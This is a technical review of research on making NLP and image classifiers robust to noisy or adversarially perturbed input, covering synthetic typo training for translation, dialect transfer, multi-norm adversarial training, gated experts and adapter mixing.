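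Substitution alone lowers the score by half a point, which may be chance, but removing it from the full mix lowers the score by 3.11 points. The extra noise can't be the whole reason, because adding the same amount of swaps to the other three edits barely raises the score. Substitution seems to help only in combination with other edits. That would be some evidence that variety itself helps, but weak evidence, because it rests on a single pair of runs.

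### Why this mixture reached human errors

Omissions made up about a third of the German errors that Belinkov and Bisk sorted by hand, but their training noise had no deletions. The share of errors that drop a letter is actually larger, because several that they classed as phonetic also do so, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" and "gekrigt" for "gekriegt". Deleting letters at random will produce many of these misspellings and many similar ones.

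Karpukhin and colleagues suggest instead that a character network trained on deletions and insertions has to learn to tolerate letters in unexpected positions, because these edits change the distances between the remaining letters. Swaps and substitutions would require less of this tolerance because they don't change the word's length.

If deletion training works because deletions resemble human omissions, it should help with omitted letters but do little for errors such as "Tud" for "Tut", where one letter replaces another. If it works by making the network more tolerant in general, it should help with both. Scoring human errors separately by type of edit would show which explanation is right, but the published scores pool all the errors. The Latvian experiments by Bergmanis and colleagues provide some support for general tolerance, since training on swaps also protected against deleted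 and inserted letters.

The newer translator could also have contributed, since the two studies differ in design as well as in noise. It is unlikely to be the main reason, because the same transformer gained only 2.5 points from random edits in the ablation without deletions.

The model had never trained on misspellings made by people, but it had trained on the edits that describe most of them, so they were not completely new to it. Its success was therefore in generalising to a new source of noise more than to a new way of corrupting text.

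### Reddit comments

Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their method on unaltered text, where it made no clear difference. Training with random edits lowered the score on English comments translated into French from 21.1 to 20.6 and raised the score in the other direction from 23.6 to 24.1.

The comments come from *MTNT* (Michel and Neubig, 2018), a test set for noisy translation. Michel and Neubig collected them from the discussion site Reddit and paid professionals to translate them. To find noisy English and French comments, they kept only those with at least one word missing from a large clean corpus and at least one line to which a language model trained on that corpus assigned a very low probability. This selects for names, slang and words borrowed from other languages just as much as for typos. Their examples include "tbh" for "to be honest", "mdr" (the French equivalent of "lol")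 and "This is so kawaii", as well as emojis and masked swear words.

Karpukhin and colleagues call the result preliminary and give two reasons for the lack of improvement. The first is that misspellings are a fairly small part of what makes these comments unusual. The second is that many unusual spellings are too far from the standard form, as when French writers shorten "catholique" to "catho", which removes five letters, whereas the training noise never made more than one edit to a word.

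The first reason, that the comments contain few misspellings, may be sufficient. Michel and Neubig counted 2.2 spelling errors per 100 words in the English comments and 4.6 in the French ones, though the French figure is too high because the spell checker counted names as errors. In the test with inserted misspellings, a French text with errors in 3.3% of its words gained 1.15 points from noise training, while German and Czech texts with slightly fewer errors gained almost nothing. A change of half a point on Reddit is about what we would expect from these figures. The Reddit result is therefore little help in judging whether the method copes with real typos, because the comments contained too few to affect the score much.

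Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate Reddit more closely. They started with a French-English translator trained on proceedings of the European Parliament, which scored 14.42 on the Reddit test. They then continued its training on 100,000 parliamentary sentences with added or dropped letters, stray function words, swear words and emoticons, at rates based on the Reddit data, and the score fell to 13.53. Continuing instead with about 19,000 real Reddit sentences gave 23.74, and training on the synthetic noise before the Reddit sentences gave 25.05. Part of this last increase may come from the additional training alone, as training on clean TED sentences before the Reddit sentences gave 24.10.

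Their other method did much better, without training directly on Reddit sentences. They translated French parliamentary text into English and back, using models trained partly on Reddit and a tag to select Reddit's style. Training on the resulting imitation raised the score from 14.42 to 20.49. The imitation contains Reddit's vocabulary and phrasing as well as its errors, so the gain fits the view that vocabulary and style are most of the difficulty. However, this doesn't test the method on held-out noise, because the models that produced the imitation were trained on Reddit training data.

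### Sentences that users typed into a translator

Reddit comments have no corrected versions, so we can't measure how much of the translator's trouble comes from misspellings. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) built a test set of 2,223 Czech sentences that people had typed into the translation site Reverso, along with hand-corrected versions and English translations.

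One program for generating training noise adds eight groups of errors, including missing accents, wrong capitals, misspellings, wrong word endings, and mistakes in punctuation and word order. It sets the frequency of each group from corrected texts by a particular set of writers, such as Czech schoolchildren, foreign learners or participants in web discussions. It can also raise or lower the total number of errors while keeping their proportions.

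| System | Sentences as typed | Corrected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained on clean and noisy text | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Automatic correction, then the clean-trained translator | 44.1 | 50.4 |

The users' errors lowered the clean-trained translator's score by 7.6 BLEU points, and noise training recovered 3.7 of them (49%). This is close to the German result with inserted misspellings, but here the sentences contained only their writers' own errors. Noise training lowered the score on corrected sentences by just 0.4 points. Running a separate error-correction model first helped much less, although in the same study it worked better than noise training for grammatical tagging and for finding names, where there was less training data.

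So synthetic noise can help with authentic text when errors cause much of the difficulty. This test was more favourable than the Reddit one because the program had learned its error rates from Czech writers, including people writing informally online. It also imitated missing accents, which are common in informal Czech and which random letter edits reproduce badly.

### Does the amount matter more than the type?

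Náplava and colleagues conclude from their wider tests that the amount of noise in a text matters far more than the kinds of error. This appears to contradict the ablation above, where the choice of edits changed the score by eight points.

Náplava and colleagues measured how noise damages models trained on clean text. As they increased the share of edited words to 30%, performance fell roughly in a straight line, and at a similar rate for texts imitating schoolchildren's errors and texts imitating foreign learners' errors. Both groups make a broad mixture of errors, though in different proportions. The finding doesn't cover texts with only one kind of error, and their own results include large exceptions. Removing every accent from informal Czech lowered the translation system's score by about ten BLEU points. Putting English text entirely into lower case cut a name-finding system's F1,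 a score that combines missed names and false alarms, from 91.68 to 49.01. Because the models were trained on clean text, the finding also doesn't imply that developers can train on any type of noise, provided there is enough of it.

They ran one experiment on the amount of noise in training. For each of four groups of Czech writers, they trained a grammatical tagger with increasing amounts of that group's noise and tested it at the group's real error rate. Training near the real rate always gave the best result. This suggests that the 40% rate in the translation experiments may be too high for the light noise in ordinary writing. That rate happens to match the most heavily misspelled German test, and Karpukhin and colleagues report no other overall rate for the full mix.

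Experiments on dialects show the effect of the amount of noise more clearly. For a model trained on the standard language, dialect spelling resembles misspelling. For example, "sonnig" (sunny) is "sunnig" in Swiss German, and BERT, a widely used pretrained model, splits the two words into different tokens. Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, trained German BERT to recognise what a spoken-style command asks for, such as setting an alarm. They used the same four edits as Karpukhin and colleagues in two arrangements. The "joint" arrangement adds one noisy copy containing all four edits to the clean data, while the "stacked" arrangement adds four noisy copies, one for each edit.

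The stacked models did better on average, which Srivastava and Chiang attribute partly to the greater number of spellings in the training data. But stacking also adds more noise overall, because it uses four noisy copies for each clean one. The next table sorts the results by the share of altered words across all copies. Accuracy is the average over standard German, two dialects and four other languages.

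| Arrangement | Altered words in each noisy copy | Altered words overall | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 0% | 58.2% |
| Joint | 25% | 12.5% | 58.9% |
| Stacked | 25% | 20% | 71.0% |
| Joint | 50% | 25% | 73.6% |
| Joint | 75% | 37.5% | 75.1% |
| Stacked | 50% | 40% | 75.2% |
| Joint | 100% | 50% | 77.8% |
| Stacked | 75% | 60% | 76.9% |
| Stacked | 100% | 80% | 78.2% |

When the models are sorted this way, the advantage of stacking mostly disappears. Accuracy rises with the total amount of noise, however it is arranged, except for one reversal within the margin of error. Accuracy on Swiss German alone rose from 74.9% to 95.3%. All eight noisy models saw the four edits in equal proportions and trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison isolates the effect of amount fairly well. Amount may well also explain a good part of the full mix's six-point advantage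 over deletion alone in the translation ablation.

More noise does not always improve accuracy. In *Does Manipulating Tokenization Aid Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Blaschke, Schütze and Plank (2023) trained models to label each word's part of speech in a standard language, with between 0% and 95% of the training words altered, and tested them on related dialects. A German model's accuracy on Alsatian rose from 44% without noise to 71% with 15% of the words altered and 78% with 75% altered. The accuracy of a model trained on standard Arabic and tested on Egyptian Arabic rose from 64% to 66% at the lowest noise level, then fell to 50% at the highest. Any amount of noise lowered one Norwegian model's accuracy on dialects.

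The best predictor they found was how often the tokeniser splits words. Accuracy was usually highest when the noisy training text had about the same share of split words as the dialect text, although this rule failed for one model on Finnish dialects. The rule may explain why Náplava and colleagues got the best results near the real error rate. A developer could also use it to choose the amount of noise from a sample of unlabelled text, without knowing which errors the text contains.

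Letter noise has the same limit with dialects as with Reddit. Swiss German speakers may call an alarm "Wecker" where the German training commands use "Alarm", and no amount of letter noise connects these words. Srivastava and Chiang found that noise didn't help classify the sentiment of Latin American tweets or the topics of Moldovan news, tasks that depend less on recognising a few key words.

### Noise that a model can easily recognise

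If types differ in value, a developer would like to know in advance which ones are worth including. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, propose measuring how easily a model learns to recognise that a text contains a given noise type. They call this the type's learnability. It takes four steps to measure:

1. Give every text a new label, 0 or 1, by tossing a coin. The original label plays no part.
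2. Add the noise to each training text labelled 1 with probability p, and leave the texts labelled 0 alone.
3. Train the model to predict the new labels. Since the labels are random, the noise is the only useful clue.
4. Take the test texts labelled 1 and measure the model's accuracy on them twice, once with noise in all of them and once with noise in none.

The learnability at p is the difference between the two accuracies:

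learnability(p) = accuracy with noise − accuracy without noise

A model that detects the noise perfectly predicts 1 for every noisy text and 0 for every clean one. All these texts have the label 1, so its accuracy is 1 on the noisy texts and 0 on the clean ones, and the learnability is 1. A model that has not learned to detect the noise makes the same predictions with and without it, so the learnability is 0. The labels must be random because, if only positive film reviews were made noisy, the model could tell the two groups apart by their content.

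When p is 1, every model learns to recognise every noise type, so the results are informative only when very few training texts contain the noise. Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure for eight values of p, from 0.001 to 1, and plotted learnability against p on a logarithmic scale. The area under the curve is the average learnability, which is high for noise that a model can learn to recognise from a few examples.

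They then compared it with two other quantities, using models trained on the original labels:

robustness = clean-trained model's accuracy on noisy text − its accuracy on clean text

training gain = noise-trained model's accuracy on noisy text − clean-trained model's accuracy on noisy text

Robustness is usually negative, and a large negative number means heavy damage. The experiments tested BERT and three other models on eight noise types, including keyboard slips, shuffled words, added or missing spaces, look-alike letters and "leet" spelling, which writes "then" as "t43n". The table gives the rank correlations across all pairs of model and noise type. A rank correlation of 1 means that the pairs fall in the same order on both quantities, and −1 means that they fall in the opposite order.

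| Average learnability compared with | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | Quora question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | −0.643 | −0.821 | −0.695 |
| Training gain | 0.756 | 0.846 | 0.750 |

The more easily a model learns to recognise a type of noise, the more damage that noise tends to do when the model hasn't trained on it, and the more training on it tends to help. Leet spelling and look-alike letters had the highest average learnability on all three datasets, probably because they change a text's tokens drastically. Keyboard slips were in the lower half. The ranking also depends on the model. In film reviews, shuffled words were among the easiest types of noise for BERT to recognise and the hardest for an older recurrent network.

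The second row of correlations is less informative than it looks because the clean-trained model's accuracy on noisy text appears in both definitions, with opposite signs. If noise training always restored accuracy completely, the gain would equal the damage, and anything that predicted one would predict the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that the larger gain is not just due to more room for improvement, but they say they have not established a causal link between learnability and robustness. Correlating learnability with the share of lost accuracy that noise training recovers would be a better test.

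The measure takes a lot of computation to use as a practical guide because it requires eight rounds of training for each noise type. On film reviews, a single round at p = 0.02 did almost as well, with correlations of −0.636 and 0.743. At p = 0.05, the correlations were only −0.158 and 0.136, so this shortcut depends on choosing the right value of p.

All these gains are on the same noise type that the model trained on. Learnability can help a developer choose which known noise types to include in training, at least for two-class classifiers, the only kind in the study. It does not predict which types will help with noise that was not in the training data, as deletions did with human misspellings. Easily recognised noise might be a poor choice for that purpose, because a model that can identify leet spelling could learn a way of reading it that doesn't help with anything else. Nobody has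 measured the learnability of deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps and compared it with how much each helps against human errors, though the experiment would be simple.

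## The trade-off between kinds of perturbation in image classifiers

When Belinkov and Bisk trained a French translation model on three kinds of noise at once, it scored three to four BLEU points lower on each kind than a model trained on that kind alone. Their experiment couldn't show whether this loss is unavoidable. Researchers working on image classifiers have studied the question more formally: they have defined what a model facing several kinds of perturbation should minimise, proved that two kinds can conflict, and built gates that choose between specialised networks. The mathematics is easier for images than for text because an image is a list of numbers.

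### Perturbation types

A perturbation r is a list of amounts to add to the pixel values of an image x. A perturbation type is a set S of permitted perturbations. Three common types each set a limit ε on a different norm (a measure of the perturbation's size).

| Type | What must stay below ε | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any one pixel value | Slight changes to every pixel |
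| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | Moderate changes to many pixels |
| ℓ1 | The sum of the sizes of all changes | Large changes to a few pixels |

Each type has its own ε. Other types rotate the image or shift it sideways. In most of these experiments, an attacker searches the set S of allowed perturbations for the most damaging one, whereas the machine translation experiments mostly used random noise.

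### The average and the worst case

Suppose a model f must cope with n perturbation types, S₁ to Sₙ. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, set out two quantities that training could minimise for each image x with correct label y:

average loss = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over r in Sᵢ of L(f(x + r), y)

worst-case loss = maxᵢ max over r in Sᵢ of L(f(x + r), y)

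The average loss is the mean, across perturbation types, of the highest loss the attacker can cause with each type. The worst-case loss is the highest loss the attacker can cause with any type, and that type can differ between images. The corresponding training strategies are "avg", which trains on one attacked copy of each image per type, and "max", which trains only on the copy with the highest loss. Both need n attacks per image, one for each type, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of types. Belinkov and Bisk's mixed-noise training corresponds to the average loss, but it draws noise at random instead of searching for the most damaging perturbation.

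The average accuracy doesn't show whether a model fails on the same images under every type of perturbation. On a test set of 100 images, the earlier classifier with 80% accuracy under each of two perturbations, A and B, would misclassify 20 images under each, but these may or may not be the same 20.

| How the failures fall | Right under both | Right under A only | Right under B only | Wrong under both | Worst-case accuracy |
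|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same images | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| Independently | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 64% |
| On different images | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60% |

The average accuracy is 80% in every row. If the accuracies under n types are a₁ to aₙ, worst-case accuracy is at most the smallest of them and at least a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. With three types at 80% each, it can be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

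*Auto-ART* (2026) reports tests of ten image models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone, and worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. Papers on images usually call worst-case accuracy "union accuracy", but *Generalist++* (2025) defines "union robustness" as the average over two norms, so the term needs checking each time.

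### Why two types can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no model can resist two perturbation types at once. In their simplest construction, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is yη, where η is small, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

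For example, when d = 10,000, η = 0.02 and p₀ = 0.95, one weak feature gives almost no information about the label. But the sum of all 10,000 averages 200 when y is +1 and −200 when y is −1, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. A classifier can therefore use either x₀ or the sum.

An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η = 0.04 can't change the sign of x₀, which would take a change of more than 1, but can move every weak feature by 0.04 and shift the average of their sum from 200 to −200. An ℓ1 attacker with ε = 2 can turn x₀ from 1 into −1, but a change of the same total size to the weak features would move their sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on x₀ therefore resists the ℓ∞ attack and fails under the ℓ1 attack, while one that relies on the sum does the reverse.

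A classifier that combines the features more cleverly doesn't escape the problem. After the ℓ∞ attack, an input with label +1 has the strong feature of a positive input and the weak features of a negative one. After the ℓ1 attack, an input with label −1 looks exactly the same, statistically, but has the opposite correct answer. Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 to such inputs, and q the probability that it answers +1 to their mirror images, which have a negative strong feature and positive weak ones. Then

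accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack = ½(p + 1 − q)

accuracy under the ℓ1 attack = ½(q + 1 − p)

The two accuracies add up to 1 whatever p and q are, so no classifier can average more than 50%, which it would get by always answering +1. Its worst-case accuracy can't exceed 50% either.

This applies to any function of the input, including an ensemble with a gate. The gate would have to identify the attack from the input, but in this construction both attacks produce the same distribution of inputs, so the gate could do no better than chance.

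Tramèr and Boneh also proved a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ attacks combined with rotations and shifts. They caution that their data are much simpler than real images. The result also depends on the attack budgets, because with a small enough ε neither attacker could overturn the features. The theorem shows that a conflict can be unavoidable, but experiments are needed to determine whether one exists for real images.

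### How large the conflict is in practice

Their experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The table gives the accuracy of their MNIST models in per cent.

| Training attacks | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 38.2 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 only | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 43.0 | 0.0 |
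| ℓ2 only | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 46.7 | 0.4 |
| All three, "avg" | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 63.0 | 49.9 |
| All three, "max" | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 52.4 |

If one model could match each specialist on that specialist's attack, its worst-case accuracy could be as high as 71.8%, the lowest of the three specialists' scores. The "max" model fell 19 points short of that. On CIFAR-10, with only ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, the shortfall was 5 points (61.1% compared with 66.2%).

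Part of the MNIST shortfall comes from gradient masking, a training failure. Most attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The model trained on ℓ∞ attacks learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3, so small changes to the black background have no effect and the gradient there is zero. An ℓ2 attack that followed the gradient left this model with 78.1% accuracy, but one that didn't use gradients reduced it to 14.0%. The models trained on all three attacks also learned to ignore low pixel values. This made the attacks used in training ineffective, so the models stopped learning to resist effective ones.

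Attackers can also combine types. Tramèr and Boneh divided the budget between a rotation or shift and an ℓ∞ perturbation and applied both to the same image. This lowered the accuracy of the "max" model from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Worst-case accuracy, as defined above, covers one type at a time, so it gives little information about accuracy on a sentence that contains both a typo and a homoglyph.

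### An attack that switches between norms

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, showed that a better training attack recovers much of the loss. The standard attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds ε. The best direction depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ step moves every pixel by the same amount, while an ℓ1 step moves only the one or few pixels that matter most. The "max" strategy runs a separate attack for each norm to the end and then compares the results. Maini and colleagues' method, multi steepest descent, compares them at every step:

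1. Starting from the current perturbation, take one step by each norm's rule and pull each result back within that norm's limit.
2. Compute the model's loss on each of the three results.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss, and start the next step from it.

The attack can start by changing all the pixels slightly and switch to changing a few pixels a lot when that does more damage. For models trained with each method, the table gives three accuracies and their average.

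| Data | Training method | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | "avg" | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 54.8 | 34.9 |
| MNIST | "max" | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| MNIST | Multi steepest descent | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | "avg" | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 53.8 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | "max" | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 48.7 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi steepest descent | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 55.1 | 47.0 |

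On MNIST, the "avg" and "max" models have almost the same average accuracy, but their worst-case accuracies differ by seven points. On CIFAR-10, multi steepest descent beats the "avg" model by only 1.3 points in average accuracy but by 6.4 points in worst-case accuracy.

The best specialists in this study scored 90.3%, 69.2% and 70.0% on MNIST, so if the perturbations did not conflict, the ceiling for a single model's worst-case accuracy would be 69.2%. The "max" model fell 27 points below that ceiling and multi steepest descent fell 11 points below it, so about 60% of the apparent conflict was due to the training method. The remaining 11 points may reflect a real conflict, or a better method may remove them. These figures come from 1,000 test images and have an error of about three points.

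The 42.1% for the "max" strategy is lower than the 52.4% that Tramèr and Boneh reported, mainly because Maini and colleagues used more attacks and restarted most of them ten times from different points. Under attacks close to Tramèr and Boneh's, the multi steepest descent model scored 65.2% instead of 58.4%. Comparing accuracies between papers that used different attacks is therefore unreliable.

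Maini and colleagues also ran two small tests on held-out perturbations. On MNIST, leaving ℓ2 attacks out of training lowered accuracy under a gradient-based ℓ2 attack by only about 2%. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the ℓ2 norm lies between the two norms used in training.

The other test used CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions, such as blur and compression, that the models had not been trained on. The model trained on ℓ2 attacks alone scored 82.7%, ahead of two models trained on several types of attack, "avg" (76.8%) and multi steepest descent (74.2%), and a model with no adversarial training (66.0%). The ℓ2 model's lead over multi steepest descent comes from its higher clean accuracy (90.2% against 81.1%), since the corruptions lowered both models' accuracy by about seven points.

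### Gates that choose between specialists

Specialists avoid the compromise inside a single network, but Tramèr and Boneh note that an ensemble of two models, each robust to one perturbation, may be robust to neither. They also describe a case where a gate would work. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a simple rule could send images with black edges to the rotation specialist and all others to the ℓ∞ specialist. By their figures, this would give an average accuracy of about 77%, compared with 73.0% for their single "avg" model. A gate can help when an attack leaves a visible trace, but the attacks in the theorem leave none.

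Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)*, trained a network to act as the gate. For each image x, it produces a score for every specialist, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

w = softmax(g(x))

f(x) = w₁E₁(x) + w₂E₂(x) + … + wₘEₘ(x)

Eᵢ(x) is the output of specialist i, and g(x) is the list of scores. In text, Nguyen and Le's method of mixing adapters also sets its weights separately for each input.

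The specialists include one trained on clean images and others trained on ℓ2 attacks, ℓ∞ attacks, artificial fog and artificial snow, at two strengths each. Xu and colleagues first trained the specialists separately, then trained the gate together with the specialists' last layers, using attacks on the whole system. Adding a perturbation type therefore requires a new specialist and a fairly short round of further training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for systems trained on all of these perturbations.

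| Test images | Specialist for that test | Single model, "avg" | Single model, "max" | Gated specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.25 | 66.20 | 69.88 | 83.12 |
| ℓ2 attack (PGD) | 47.97 | 33.59 | 37.85 | 47.03 |
| ℓ∞ attack (PGD) | 48.01 | 31.04 | 37.40 | 40.86 |
| Fog | 88.44 | 59.43 | 60.75 | 65.21 |
| Snow | 82.69 | 49.60 | 53.04 | 61.97 |

The gated system beats both single models in every row, though it has several times as many parameters. It nearly matches the ℓ2 specialist but falls 23 points short of the fog specialist and 21 short of the snow specialist. This is surprising, because fog and snow are easy to see, and a gate that recognised them could pass the image to the matching specialist. Either the gate spreads its weights across too many specialists or the joint training harmed the specialists.

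Against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks only, a smaller version of the system did about as well as multi steepest descent on ℓ∞ (41.95% versus 42.83%) and better on ℓ2 (48.75% versus 43.92%). Xu and colleagues don't report worst-case accuracy, but by the limits given earlier, it could be anywhere from 0% to 40.86%, based on the four perturbed rows of the table.

A harder gate picks one specialist and ignores the rest. In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) first classify the type of perturbation and then use the matching specialist. They argue that an attacker will find it hard to fool both stages, because a perturbation that fools the specialist tends to be easier for the first stage to recognise. Their system beat earlier single-model defences by over 5% against the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Their supporting theory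 concerns data on which the attacks produce different distributions, the opposite of Tramèr and Boneh's construction.

### Attacks on the gate

A gate gives the attacker a second target. Instead of fooling the right specialist, the attacker can steer the image to a wrong one.

In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) combine nine networks through a soft gate like that of Xu and colleagues. One network is first trained on clean images, four on images from a one-step attack and four on images from PGD. All nine are then trained together with the gate. All the attacks use the ℓ∞ norm, so the networks specialise by attack algorithm, and the results don't show whether the system resists several perturbation types. On CIFAR-10, the system was 64.4% accurate under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 58.3% for one network trained on PGD.

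The attacks on this system follow gradients through the gate, so they can change its weights when that raises the overall loss, but none is designed to steer an image towards a weak network. The "adaptive" attack averages gradients over one sample, but the system has no randomness, so this is ordinary PGD with 100 steps. The attacks also seem weak in general. An undefended network of the same design kept 37% accuracy under PGD with ε = 8/255, while Xu and colleagues' undefended network fell to 0% at the same ε. The 64.4% is therefore probably too high, and the gate's own robustness remains largely untested.

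Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, attacked the gate directly. They trained one network on ℓ1 attacks and another on ℓ∞ attacks, then trained a curve of intermediate weights between the two and took specialists from different points along it. A tolerance setting controls how specialised they can be, because a point qualifies only if its accuracy under its worst norm is within that many percentage points of the best on the curve. Their attack on the gate stays within the ℓ∞ limit and is designed both to send the image to the ℓ1 specialist and to make that specialist misclassify it.

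| Data | Tolerance (points) | Accuracy under the standard ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 19.71 | 14.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 22.29 | 9.74 |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 | 41.96 | 38.18 |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 | 47.53 | 15.67 |

Greater specialisation raised accuracy under the standard attack and lowered it under the targeted one. On ImageNet-100, the system that is far easier to break would have looked like the better one in a test without the targeted attack.

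The targeted attack also weakens Zhang and Wang's main result. With the tolerance of 2, they report a worst-case accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% for the best single model. But the targeted attack is a permitted ℓ∞ attack, so the true worst-case accuracy is at most 14.58%, below the single model's figure. On ImageNet-100, the lead shrinks from about two points to less than one.

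### What carries over to text

The two objectives and the limits on worst-case accuracy also apply to text when x′, the altered text, replaces x + r. But the limits require each answer to be either right or wrong, so they suit spam filters better than translators. The lowest BLEU score in a row of Belinkov and Bisk's table shows which noise type is worst for the test set as a whole. This is a milder test than choosing the worst type for each sentence separately.

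The reason for the conflict also applies to text, because keyboard slips change the letters that a translator trained on scrambled words relies on. The strict form of the theorem also requires altered inputs that look alike but have different correct answers. Swapping two letters turns "form" into "from", but the rest of the sentence usually makes clear which word the writer meant. Unavoidable conflicts are therefore probably rarer in text than in Tramèr and Boneh's construction, at least when the noise leaves most words intact.

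The training methods transfer less easily to text. A pixel can change by a hundredth of its range, but a letter either changes or doesn't, so multi steepest descent can't take small steps on the text itself. Gradients can only help choose which edits to try, as in Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack on translation models. The "max" strategy doesn't need small steps, so a developer can make one altered version of a sentence with each noise rule and train on the version with the highest loss.

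Text also lacks a common measure of perturbation size. The three image norms all measure changes to the same pixel values, although researchers still have to choose an ε for each. Counting edited characters would give the same score to an invisible homoglyph and an obvious typo, and a much higher score to a harmless paraphrase. The noise type that seems worst may therefore just be the one that the researcher applied most heavily.

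Finally, taking the worst of several random noise types doesn't give a true worst case. Suppose a random set of letter swaps fools a classifier on a given message 10% of the time. The classifier is right on a single draw with probability 0.9, but right on all of ten independent draws with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attacker who can keep trying will nearly always succeed, so a worst-case accuracy based on random noise means little without the number of draws per input.

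## Text classifiers with a separate adapter for each attack

The gated image systems combine the outputs of whole networks. Nguyen and Le applied a similar idea to text classifiers in AdpMixup, which averages the weights of small adapters instead. They trained one adapter on clean text and one on each known attack. For each new input, AdpMixup mixes the adapters in proportions that depend on how uncertain the model's predictions are with each one. In their tests, it beat a single model trained on clean and attacked text together, even on held-out attacks. However, the tests were easier than they look, and some of the models trained on attacked text seem to have learned shortcuts.

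### Adapters and averaged weights

The adapters have a common design. Each one sits inside a layer of the pretrained model and adds a small correction to the vector h that passes through:

h → h + U · σ(D · h)

The matrix D maps h to a shorter list of numbers, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and the matrix U expands the list back to full length. Training changes only D and U. The shorter list has 256 numbers in the BERT models and 64 in the models based on RoBERTa, a BERT variant with more pretraining. By a rough count, the adapters have about 9% as many weights as BERT and 2% as many as RoBERTa.

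If θ₀ stands for the fixed pretrained weights, the mixed model has the weights

θ = θ₀ + β · A_clean + (1 − β) · A_attack

where A_clean and A_attack are the two adapters and β is the mixing coefficient. Averaging the weights is not the same as averaging the two models' outputs, because of the nonlinear function and because U multiplies D. The two models share all their other weights, which keeps them close enough to average.

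*Marrying Adapters and Mixup to Efficiently Enhance the Adversarial Robustness* (Nguyen and Le, 2024), an earlier version of the work, shows how abruptly whole models can fail when averaged. Nguyen and Le averaged a RoBERTa model trained on clean text with one trained on text altered by TextFooler, the synonym attack described earlier. The task, QNLI, is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Accuracy on clean text was 49.5%, no better than guessing, with 40% of the weight on the clean model, 67.1% with equal weights, and 92.6% with 60% on the clean model. Over the same range, accuracy on attacked text fell only from 62.4% to 60.7%. An equal average can therefore be much less accurate on clean text than a slightly different one, which matters because the published comparison uses equal averages as baselines.

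### From uncertainty to a mix

A classifier gives each class a probability p. Entropy measures how evenly it spreads them:

H = −Σ p · log p

With two classes and natural logarithms, H is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 0.69 when each has half. Nguyen and Le expect the clean-trained model to be confident on clean text and unsure on attacked text. With one known attack, AdpMixup works as follows:

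1. In advance, run the clean model on 100 clean training texts and record the lowest and highest entropy, min and max.
2. Run the clean model on the new text x and compute a_clean = (max − H_clean(x)) / (max − min).
3. Run the attack model on x and compute a second coefficient, a_attack, from its entropy.
4. Average the two coefficients to get β.
5. Mix the adapters with this β and run the mixed model to get the answer.

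Suppose the recorded entropies range from 0.05 to 0.65, and the clean model gives one class a probability of 80% on a new text. The entropy of that prediction is 0.50, so a_clean = (0.65 − 0.50) / (0.65 − 0.05) = 0.25.

The third step is ambiguous. Nguyen and Le call the calculation "minimum normalization" but give no formula. They describe a_attack as the contribution of the attack adapter, yet in their equation it multiplies the clean adapter. The equation makes sense if

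a_attack = (H_attack(x) − min) / (max − min)

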